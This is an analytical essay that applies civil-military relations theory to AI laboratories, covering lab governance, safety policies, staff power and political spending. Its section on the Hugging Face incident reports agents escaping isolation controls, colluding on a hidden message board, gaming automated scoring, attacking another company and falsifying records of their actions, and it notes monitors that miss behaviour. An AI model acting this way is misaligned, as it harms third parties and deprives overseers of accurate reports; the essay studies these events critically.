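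It is uncertain how much of this Huntington caused. Most organisations dislike outside supervision and blame others for failure, and Brooks acknowledges that armies would want autonomy even without Huntington's influence. She argues that his norms make these tendencies worse because they lead officers to see a civilian's annoying question as a violation of principle. That is plausible, but a proper test would compare officers who had learned Huntington's theory with officers who had not. Her article mainly offers surveys and episodes from an army in which nearly everyone had learned it.

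### Professionals who took power

Comparisons with other countries avoid part of this problem, but they raise the more serious possibility that professionalism does not restrain officers at all. Finer argued that professionalism could push officers into politics unless they also believed in civilian supremacy. Brooks notes that scholars of Latin America and Asia have often seen professional armies enter politics to defend their autonomy and their mission.

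The best-known case is Brazil, where the army seized power in 1964 and held it until 1985. The political scientist Alfred Stepan argued in a 1973 essay on the "new professionalism" that the effect of professional training depends on what officers train for. Officers who prepare to fight foreign armies can leave domestic policy to politicians, as Huntington expected. Brazil's officers were preparing to fight insurgents at home and came to believe that poverty and weak government caused insurgency, so they studied economics and public administration as part of their military work. Their schooling and expertise made them confident that they could run the country and gave them a professional reason to do it.

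A defender of Huntington would again make the theory true by definition by answering that these officers had left their proper field and so were no longer professionals. The defender would do better to concede Stepan's point and say that objective control works only where the military's job is external defence. That would concede a lot, because somebody has to decide what the job is, and officers with enough autonomy to define the threats they face can enlarge their field until it includes the government.

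Robert Egnell compared American and British forces, neither of which anyone expected to seize power, in operations that combine fighting with rebuilding a state. He linked the American approach to Huntington's separation and the British approach to closer integration, with civil servants and officers working side by side in the Ministry of Defence. He argued that this contact prepared British forces better for such operations, while separation encouraged the Americans to concentrate on conventional battle. The comparison is suggestive, but Britain's long experience of colonial policing and Northern Ireland could account for much of the difference, and its later difficulties in Basra and Helmand make the advantage look smaller. It also concerns how well armies perform, so it adds nothing to Stepan's evidence about whether they obey.

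### Huntington's remaining defenders

At a 2015 conference, Michèle Flournoy, a former senior Pentagon official, dismissed the idea of separate civilian and military realms. Foreign Policy's *Who is right about how our nation wages war* (2015) reported her as saying that "it's an Eliot Cohen world" and that civilians do not decide to go to war and then get out of the military's way.

The defence analyst Thomas Donnelly disagreed in a chapter published the following year. According to a summary in Defense & Aerospace Report, he argued that the American defence establishment praises energetic civilian oversight but behaves as Huntington recommended, rigidly separating soldiers' decisions from civilians'. Trump's actions soon afterwards and public opinion both fit Donnelly's description better than Flournoy's. In a 2013 survey that Brooks cites, 83 per cent of civilians and 76 per cent of veterans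 in the general population thought a president at war should basically follow the generals' advice.

Donnelly and the critics may be describing different parts of the same relationship. Officers, and apparently most of the public, expect separate spheres. Some presidents find it convenient to respect them, while others, like Obama in 2009, do not. If this reading is right, "never practised" is too strong. Americans have practised objective control partially and intermittently, usually at the president's discretion, which means the president can often withdraw the military's autonomy.

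One could also defend Huntington as describing an ideal. Kasurak calls the theory "strongly normative", meaning that it prescribes how civilians and officers should behave, and a norm does not become false when people break it. Judges are sometimes biased, but they should still try to be impartial. Brooks herself credits Huntington's norms with establishing a baseline of nonpartisanship and deference to civilians. The United States has never had a serious military coup attempt, and a European colleague once told Feaver that his own country aspired to the kind of civil-military relations that Americans described as a decline.

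This is a good answer to the complaint that objective control was never fully in place. It is less convincing against Brooks, because an ideal can do harm when only one side holds it. An officer who expects autonomy will feel wronged when a president asks questions, even though the president has every right to ask them. Moving closer to the ideal would help only if civilians did so too, and the episodes in Afghanistan are a reason for them not to.

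Donald Travis of the US Army War College proposed a compromise in *Saving Samuel Huntington and the Need for Pragmatic Civil–Military Relations* (2017). His "pragmatic civilian control" combines Huntington's theory with ideas from Janowitz and from American political philosophy. Travis thought the right relationship depends on the kind of war, and that objective control would still suit certain conditions and operations. A president might reasonably give commanders more freedom in a conventional tank battle than in a counterinsurgency campaign, where a single raid can alienate a government he needs as an ally.

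Pragmatic control is difficult to apply because people disagree about what kind of war they are in. McChrystal and Obama disagreed about how large the war in Afghanistan should be, and a list of war types could not have settled the question. If the president decides what kind of war it is, he also decides how much autonomy his officers get, and pragmatic control becomes a version of Cohen's view with more delegation.

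The Strategy Bridge's *Improving Advice and Earning Autonomy* (2017) accepts this more openly. It says that Huntington's shadow has "warped" American theory and practice. It advises military leaders to adapt their advice as political conditions change, anticipate problems without waiting for politicians to define an end state, and show how military tools can serve civilian goals. Officers who do this, it argues, will earn more trust and autonomy. Huntington instead wanted civilians to grant autonomy first, and expected obedience to follow from it.

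## Whether laboratory researchers are a profession that can restrain its leaders

Huntington relied on the military profession to hold officers to its standards. If AI researchers also form a profession, a laboratory's staff might stop its leaders from doing something dangerous or unlawful even when no government is watching. Huntington's three marks of a profession are expertise, responsibility and corporateness. AI researchers have much of the expertise, but it is hard to say to whom they are responsible, and they have almost no corporateness.

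### Expertise and the Hugging Face incident

Huntington saw officers' expertise as managing violence, which includes directing it in battle. The equivalent for a researcher would be training a powerful model, predicting what it will do and keeping it within limits. Very few people can train a frontier model, and it is less certain that they can direct one.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit security flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls that isolated them from the internet. They then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

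OpenAI let three outsiders investigate on its premises for six days, two from the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, copies of a model working through tasks on their own, and had accidentally given some of them impossible tasks. Many of these agents looked for ways to cheat, and one set up a message board that others found, although OpenAI had intended to keep the agents apart. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face. They were mainly trying to find out how the automated scoring worked so they could get passing scores on tasks they could not complete.

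Some agents ran experiments to get results that would help the others, even though this would probably ruin their own scores. In the reasoning the investigators examined, agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task but joined it anyway. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack took part. About 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained some falsified record of what the agent had done, so the evidence staff would use to supervise the agents was partly unreliable.

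Feaver held that a military should do only what civilians authorise, and nobody at OpenAI had authorised an attack on another company. A general whose troops attacked a bystander during an exercise would have to answer for it, however difficult the troops were to train. OpenAI's staff also had some warning, since CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the behaviour appeared in the company's research environment more than two months earlier. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed several warning signs or failed to act on them. OpenAI concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment (getting models to pursue the aims their developers intend) as of security.

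In the researchers' defence, the models were running with reduced safeguards. A heading in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. If that is right, the staff knew how to catch this behaviour but had not applied the method to their own research. That would be a failure of practice, which professions can correct, more than a sign of limited knowledge. But the outside investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and were not tasked with confirming its claims. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) adds that OpenAI asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July, which left out the earlier warnings.

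Anthropic's figures give an idea of how much researchers now have to supervise. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that in August 2026 about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time. An automated monitor checked every action beforehand and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or over 20,000 in a month. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 reached a human. Generals also work from reports and cannot watch every soldier, so indirect supervision does not disqualify researchers from being professionals. But the monitoring figures include only what the monitors caught, and the Hugging Face incident is a reason to worry about what monitors miss.

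### Who the client is

For Huntington, an officer's client is society, and the government tells him what society wants. Laboratory researchers work for companies that have investors and customers, and some of these companies also have a written duty to humanity.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI declared that its primary fiduciary duty, the duty to put someone else's interests first, was to humanity. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires its directors to weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Willison (2026) quotes its incorporation papers, which in 2021 gave that purpose as developing AI responsibly for humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement" and in later versions refer to humanity's "long term benefit". The company's 2026 prospectus, quoted in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, describes balancing this purpose with stockholders' financial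 interests and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct.

Humanity is an unusual client because it cannot give instructions, take its business elsewhere, or sue. Delaware law lets only stockholders with a large enough holding go to court to enforce the balance between stockholders' interests and the public benefit. A director can therefore defend a wide range of decisions as good for humanity, and a researcher who disagrees has no client to consult. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* cites Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, who expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly.

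Anthropic created a trust to act on humanity's behalf. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees who have no financial stake in the company and whose power to choose directors would grow to cover a majority of the board. According to Anthropic, the existing trustees select new ones in consultation with the company. When Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined the board, Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the Trust now formed a majority. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the Trust cannot dismiss the chief executive itself and would have to act through the directors it elects.

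The company's share structure limits the Trust further. The seven co-founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of directors the Trust does not choose. According to HeadTopics, the Trust elects three of the seven directors and other shareholders elect three. The Trust nominates the seventh, but needs the consent of a committee that the founders are likely to control. In a dispute with the founders, the Trust could therefore be sure of only three seats. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is putting Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the nominating committee.

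Anthropic's filing calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. They may well be, and the arrangement protects them from investors who want faster profits. But it restrains investors much more than it restrains founders. It also gives researchers little formal power, since the class of shares meant for other employees carries votes only on limited matters.

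In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its best-known public promise. Since 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, had committed it not to train or deploy dangerous models without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Most readers took this as a pledge to pause if it fell behind on safety. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to delay in only two situations. In the first, it has a clear lead in building a "highly capable" model, defined as one that can compress two years of AI progress into one. In the second, all competitors with such models can show that they have contained the risk, and Anthropic has yet to match them. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it can still pause whenever it sees fit, but that leaves the choice with the company.

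Anthropic mainly argues that if a careful developer stops alone, the least careful ones set the pace. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (reported in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI, adds that the old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it would trigger expensive measures or a pause.

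The old pledge was also weaker than it looked. Williams and Freund found that a footnote had allowed Anthropic to lower its protections if a competitor was going ahead without equivalent ones. They concluded that an honest policy is better than a promise the company would not keep, although they think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many people who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments.

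Doctors face a version of the same problem. A doctor who refuses to prescribe a dangerous drug may lose the patient to a colleague, but the colleague who prescribes it may lose his licence. The profession's rules therefore make it easier to refuse. Anthropic argues, in effect, that AI has no such rules, and concedes in its policy that the best solution is probably for third parties to govern all the leading developers. OpenAI argued similarly in June 2026 that democratic governments must ultimately determine the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A laboratory's sense of responsibility is therefore fragile partly because nothing holds its rivals to the same standard.

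The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether Anthropic has assessed a risk adequately and may go ahead. The board and the Trust must also approve only when the company's case depends heavily on the risks that rivals' models already pose. In April 2026 the Trust gained the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. This gives trustees and reviewers a real check on the quality of the evidence, but the researchers who wrote the assessment have no veto over what their leaders do with it.

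### No licence to lose

Nobody needs a licence to train a frontier model. Professional codes do exist, and the Association for Computing Machinery, for example, can expel members who violate its code of ethics. But laboratories do not require their researchers to belong to the association, so expulsion would not bar a researcher from working in the way that being struck off bars a lawyer from practising.

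In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt argued that ethical principles work in medicine because of supports that AI development lacked. By then, companies and governments had published dozens of lists of ethical principles for AI, many of which resembled those of medical ethics. Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and owe the patient a fiduciary duty. They also have a long professional history that has produced detailed norms, tested ways of turning principles into practice, and legal and professional bodies that can punish those who fail. Without these supports, he thought, agreement on principles could hide deep disagreement about what anyone should do.

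Some of the supports had begun to appear by 2026. Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have adopted safety frameworks since Anthropic's first, and note that the frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. AI developers therefore have more shared methods and more legal accountability than in 2019. But the duties fall mostly on companies. A fine for a missing report encourages a company to file the next one, whereas a medical board can bar an individual doctor from practising anywhere in its jurisdiction.

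Researchers who object also have more protection than they used to. Under Anthropic's policy, staff can report possible breaches anonymously, and a board member receives any report about the Responsible Scaling Officer. The company promises to protect people who report from retaliation, and not to use non-disparagement clauses, which forbid criticism of an employer, to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. These rules are useful to anyone trying to restrain a laboratory's leaders, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy and the board approves them, so the company can withdraw these protections.

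Outside scrutiny has developed fastest. Anthropic wrote in February that there were no well-established organisations or procedures for reviewing its risk reports. METR has since reviewed one part of the first report, and in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* it recommends that Anthropic survey more of its staff about their use of the models and ask better questions. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic also plans to let evaluators from several organisations work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR called after the Hugging Face attack for independent investigations of such incidents that would trace misbehaviour to its causes in training.

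That first investigation was less independent than METR's proposal called for. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published findings, although the investigators said that, except where noted, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions. In the online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, one commenter wanted neutral investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the NTSB, the American agency that investigates transport accidents. Even an agency like that could only examine an accident, not bar a negligent researcher from the field.

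In Huntington's scheme, officers decide one another's promotion, but a researcher's promotion depends on a company that wants to release its next model. A researcher who disapproves can usually do little more than leave. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks Anthropic's employees to write down in advance what evidence would make them quit. The exercise would give each employee a private standard to hold to. But when someone resigns over theirs, the company can hire a person with a different standard, and no professional body will tell the newcomer to refuse the same work.

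### What OpenAI's staff did in November 2023

Huntington and Janowitz disagreed about what should restrain an officer, but both assumed that leaders could not do without officers. In 2023, the leaders of AI laboratories likewise seemed unable to do without their researchers.

On 17 November that year, OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The board belonged to the non-profit that controlled the company, and its job was to put the mission of benefiting humanity ahead of profit. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to accept Microsoft's offer unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had removed Altman, also signed. By 22 November OpenAI had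 agreed to take Altman back, and three of those four directors lost their seats.

The revolt is very good evidence that the laboratory's staff had power. More than 90 per cent of them credibly threatened to leave, and the board gave way within days. But they used that power to protect a leader from the board that was supposed to restrain him. When President Truman dismissed General MacArthur in 1951, many Americans were furious, but the Joint Chiefs had supported the decision and the officer corps accepted it. It would not have been professional restraint if nine-tenths of the Pentagon's officers had threatened to join another country's army unless MacArthur got his command back.

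The employees had some good reasons. The board explained very little, and its decision might have destroyed the company. A law firm that reviewed the affair reported in March 2024 that the directors had acted within their authority but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Many employees also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. And a letter that nearly all of one's colleagues have signed is hard to refuse. It is impossible to tell how much each motive mattered.

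The signatories acted as one body, which is part of what Huntington meant by corporateness, but they lacked a common standard for judging a chief executive that would have applied equally at Google or Anthropic. They were loyal to a company and the man who ran it. Janowitz's model does not explain the episode much better, since nothing suggests that the employees had weaker ties to civilian society than the directors they defeated.

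### Research with fewer researchers

Staff may lose the power they had in 2023, because laboratories are automating their own research. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Leads" here means that Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August, more than 90 per cent of the work was at this level or the one below, where Claude does large parts of a task under close direction. Claude did none of the work without a human.

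These are Anthropic's own numbers, and the measure is new. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company built what it calls a prototype from internal work records, including Slack messages. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the starting point as 1 per cent in March, which would make the rise slightly faster. The period is too short for anyone to say where the trend will lead.

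Humans still supervised every task in the 26 per cent of work that a model led, so that figure does not mean that 26 per cent of the staff are unnecessary. The people who remain may even become harder to replace. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. A reviewer who refuses to approve a change can hold up much automated work, at least until the company trusts a model to do the reviewing.

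Employees' ability to restrain a laboratory's leaders also depends on how many of them the laboratory needs. Anthropic has described a future in which companies of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or 100,000. A chief executive who needs thousands of employees has to keep people with differing moral views reasonably satisfied, and some of them will talk to journalists or regulators, whereas one who needs only a hundred can choose them for their loyalty. This is the mechanism behind Forethought's warning about loyal AI workforces. It would weaken Huntington's model because few members of the profession would be left to enforce its standards, and Janowitz's because even broad recruitment would connect the laboratory to a much smaller part of society.

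Automation could also help the people who want to slow a laboratory down. During a sample week in July 2026, safety work received about 6 per cent of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research, but about 12 per cent of the computing power used for research done by AI. Automated labour might let a small safety team check far more than it could by hand. But executives still decide how much computing power the team gets, and finding a problem is of limited use if nobody can refuse to continue.

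### Obedience or values in the models

If models do the work that staff once did, some of the restraint on a laboratory's leaders will have to come from the models, and the argument between Huntington and Janowitz will apply to them too. A laboratory could train a model to follow a legitimate authority's instructions and leave moral judgement to the people giving them, as Huntington mostly wanted of officers. Or it could train a model to share the values of the society the model serves, which is closer to Janowitz's view.

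Anthropic tries to combine the two in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026. It asks Claude to refuse to help any person or group, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. Much as Forethought does, Anthropic argues that AI could replace the people whose cooperation such seizures have always needed. Claude should therefore see itself as one of these "many hands" and refuse, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether someone is gaining power by a fair process or by fraud and coercion, whether courts, elections or a free press can still hold that person to account, and whether they are acting openly.

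The constitution allows Claude to object and decline to take part, but not to lie to the people who legitimately oversee it, sabotage their work, or resist being retrained or shut down. Even if Anthropic's leadership were guilty of extreme misconduct, Claude should withdraw its help and stay passive. This is close to what democracies ask of a military officer, who should refuse an unlawful order but not march on the capital to prevent it from being carried out.

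Anthropic wants its models to be neither purely obedient nor fully independent. It argues that a model that avoids harm only because it was told to would have no other reason to avoid it if it stopped accepting instructions, and that a model that always acted on its own judgement might impose a mistaken view on everyone else. Anthropic admits that the middle course carries some of the risks of both. Its constitution covers only its general-purpose models, and the company says that some specialised ones do not fully fit it, so a government customer could not assume that a model built for a particular job would refuse in the same way.

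*Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter, proposes a different standard, under which developers would design AI agents to refuse to break the law even when their users order them to. It contrasts these agents with "AI henchmen", which would be loyal to a user and commit crimes whenever that served his interests. Fear of prison makes many human henchmen refuse, but an AI system has no such fear, so the paper argues that developers have to build the refusal in. It considers this most urgent for agents that do government work, since they could replace people who might have objected.

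This relies less than Anthropic's approach on a company's idea of good values. Legislatures make laws and courts interpret them, so citizens have some say in what the model will refuse. But a president who is seizing power may have lawyers who call each step legal, and the courts may take months to rule otherwise. A ruler who controls the legislature can also change the law first. Atkinson's objection to Huntington, that officers ready to serve any lawful government might serve a criminal one, would then apply to AI models. A model with its own values could refuse in such a case, but it could also misunderstand a situation and refuse a lawful and sensible order. Voters could then overrule it only through the company that trained it.

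That company is also one of the parties the model may need to resist. A chief executive who wanted a loyal model could try to change its training, and if they succeeded, the published constitution would no longer describe the model. Anthropic's scaling policy partly addresses this risk. The company plans to keep records of all its critical development work and search them for training that departs from the constitution. It also recommends that, once AI can dramatically speed up research, all laboratories have controls that stop any insider, including the chief executive, from misusing the models. Anthropic has not promised to follow that recommendation if its competitors do not.

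The Hugging Face incident suggests that a model's stated values may be a poor guide to its behaviour. Most of the agents that recognised the attack as unethical still took part in it. They were OpenAI's models, running with reduced safeguards, so their behaviour is weak evidence about how Claude would respond to an attempted coup. At least one agent decided that the activity was malicious and stayed out, according to a passage quoted in online discussion of the investigation. Developers therefore need to test what models do, as well as what they write about right and wrong. Laboratories can give a model the same unlawful order thousands of times, which is an advantage over armies, since an army cannot rehearse a coup to see which officers would join. The advantage will shrink if models learn to recognise such tests, and Anthropic warns in its policy that models may increasingly be able to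 detect and manipulate them.

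## Whether AI laboratories keep out of politics

Huntington offered officers autonomy on condition that they stay out of politics. The frontier laboratories already have much of that autonomy. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote that they "largely set their own rules" for managing the most serious risks. But the laboratories never promised neutrality in return, and they are now active in politics. Companies and executives fund groups that support or attack candidates, lobbyists work on bills, executives campaign in public for policies, and employees put pressure on governments and on their own leaders. Under both Huntington's theory and Janowitz's, an officer's job includes briefing a senator about a missile but not paying for advertisements against her.

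### Money for and against candidates

Most of the election money goes through super PACs, American political committees that may spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. The largest in AI is Leading the Future, which began in August 2025 with $100 million, as Moore (2025) reported in *AI Industry Picks up Crypto’s Big Money Playbook*. It supports a single national framework for AI and opposes rules that would "unduly constrain or delay AI development". Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) cites Federal Election Commission records showing that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, together with their firm, gave it $50 million. The firm invests in OpenAI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million.

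In February 2026 Anthropic pledged $20 million to Public First, which backs candidates who favour stricter oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later gave $1 million of his own money to a super PAC that supports AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*, 2026). Meta planned to spend $65 million on state contests through two groups of its own.

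The whole industry's giving is harder to establish. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts the total at over $180 million before the 2026 midterm elections and names OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, among the donors. But OpenAI told its staff in February that it gave nothing to super PACs because it wanted to keep control of its political spending, according to Gold's *Why OpenAI says it isn't spending on Super PACs* (2026). Altman said in June that he did not plan to fund campaigns, according to Mint's *'I would love to see money out of politics'* (2026). The total may still be about right, but the list of donors needs more evidence than Campaign Legal Center's general statement provides.

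OpenAI says that Brockman donated in a personal capacity. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* found reasons to doubt that the donation was fully separate from the company. Lehane had advised on setting up the network, and the head of an affiliated non-profit described OpenAI as one of his four funders and said that the corporate funders "all have a say". Leading the Future replied that it had never received money from OpenAI, and OpenAI said that Lehane was no longer involved. There is little sign that OpenAI itself gave money, but it is harder to rule out that it had influence. An army would be unlikely to accept a similar distinction between personal and official conduct if its chief of staff had spent $25 million on an election.

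Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises an analysis of election records by The Intercept, which found that the two rival networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million supporting or opposing Alex Bores. Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress, had written the RAISE Act, a state bill to regulate AI that Lehane lists among the laws OpenAI has supported. Bores lost in June. OpenAI's president had therefore helped to fund a campaign against the legislator who wrote a law the company says it wanted, much as if a general had paid to unseat a member of the committee that oversees him.

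Voters also learn very little about AI from such spending. The Los Angeles Times reported that Leading the Future planned advertisements about subjects such as the economy and immigration, which might not mention AI. Such advertisements don't inform the public of anything Brockman may know about the risks of frontier models.

### Lobbying

The laboratories spend much less on lobbying than on elections, but their lobbying spending is growing quickly. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI spent $2.22 million on federal lobbying and Anthropic spent $3.53 million, according to official figures in Fakti.bg's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US* (2026). OpenAI's spending had almost doubled in a year and Anthropic's had almost tripled, which implies that each spent a little over $1 million in the first half of 2025.

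Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) reports from company filings that Anthropic spent another $2.11 million on lobbying from July to September and OpenAI spent $1.53 million, both records. The chipmaker Nvidia spent $2.15 million. These figures add up to $5.79 million, but a watchdog group put the total at $7.5 million because Nvidia files under a different accounting rule. Over nine months Anthropic spent about $5.6 million on lobbying, less than a third of its single pledge to Public First.

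Older technology companies still outspend the AI laboratories on lobbying. Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026). That figure covers all of Google's business, so it does not show how much the company spends on behalf of Google DeepMind.

Some lobbying topics call for a laboratory's expertise more than others. OpenAI's lobbyists discussed how to evaluate the cyber abilities of frontier models, which few people outside the laboratories understand well. They also discussed copyright, where OpenAI is simply an interested party. Anthropic's list included export controls, children's safety online and a bill on who should pay for data centres' electricity. The topics alone don't show what the lobbyists asked for. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, quoted in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up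 Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), thinks the industry has been trying about equally to deter regulation and to win government support for itself.

### What employees and executives have asked for

Employees have mostly acted through open letters. Nearly a thousand people at Google and OpenAI signed one about military uses of AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, 1,134 employees of companies that build frontier models published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter about the pace of research. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta among their employers. A day later the letter had more than 1,200 signatures, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers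 across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

The open letter's signers urged the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for a slowdown, as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), but they did not ask for an immediate one. Amodei signed. OpenAI said in a statement, quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, that the world might one day need to pace AI and that it hoped to help the government develop the means. Because leaders and staff were on the same side, the letter is poor evidence that employees could restrain a leader who disagreed with them.

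The pressure on Brockman is better evidence. One OpenAI employee told Transformer that staff pushed Lehane at a tense meeting in May to clarify the company's links with Leading the Future. In June the company said that no outside political group spoke for it. Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, reports that Brockman later told staff he had no plans to give Leading the Future a second $25 million and called the matter "so much of a distraction". Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, attributes his decision to the staff.

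OpenAI's employees, who in 2023 had protected a leader from the board meant to restrain him, this time pushed one away from election spending. This is the closest the laboratories have come to officers enforcing political neutrality on one of their own. But Brockman cited only distraction and did not concede that the donation was wrong, and the first $25 million had already gone to the group.

In September the companies' leaders went further than the July letter. On September 9, Lehane called for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do, with common tests, independent assessment and rules for reporting incidents. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* describes this as a reversal. OpenAI also endorsed four California bills, some of which it had previously lobbied against, and attributed the change to the recent jump in AI capabilities.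 All four had already passed the legislature, so the endorsements came too late to influence their contents.

Three days later, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a large group of misaligned agents might do. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over much of the internet's computing power for its own use.

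He proposed that outside evaluators work permanently inside each laboratory, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting the evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would too.

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) turned these ideas into an outline for legislation and added "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. According to passages quoted in thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei also wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed, and he opposed letting companies escape liability for harm merely by complying with it.

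### Advocacy as a duty

A laboratory's staff can see dangers that legislators can learn about only from them. Only OpenAI could have told Congress about the early warning signs of the Hugging Face attack. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, OpenAI agents also took over a German website in the spring and used it as a message board, and company officials kept this quiet for weeks after they found out. Anyone who thinks experts should keep out of policy has to explain how the public would learn of such dangers.

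Doctors and lawyers also speak on policy, which supports this view. A doctor who knew that a common drug was killing patients and told only the manufacturer would be failing in her duty. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was in a similar position when he warned in September that neither the industry nor governments were ready for the risks of faster AI development (Fortune, 2026).

Experts also deserve more trust when they argue against their own interests. Reuters notes that federal requirements could reduce the companies' profits by delaying new models. But Amodei writes that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", so he evidently does not expect Anthropic to lose much by it. Both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public when their leaders made these appeals. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered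 the Hardest Test*, reports the view that Amodei's essay is marketing for the sale, though he takes the essay at face value. A possible commercial motive is a reason to want someone else to check the warnings, even though it would not make them false.

### Experts writing the terms of their own oversight

In 2025, David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", in a post quoted by Gold. Regulatory capture means that the companies a rule is supposed to restrain shape it to suit themselves. Critics close to the White House say the leading laboratories want rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow.

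This accusation does not fit OpenAI's proposal very well. Lehane wants the requirements to apply only to the few well-funded laboratories with the most capable systems, and to exempt start-ups and small developers. A newcomer would face the full requirements only when it was about to join the leaders. That could still protect the leaders from competition, but that is also when the newcomer's models would become dangerous.

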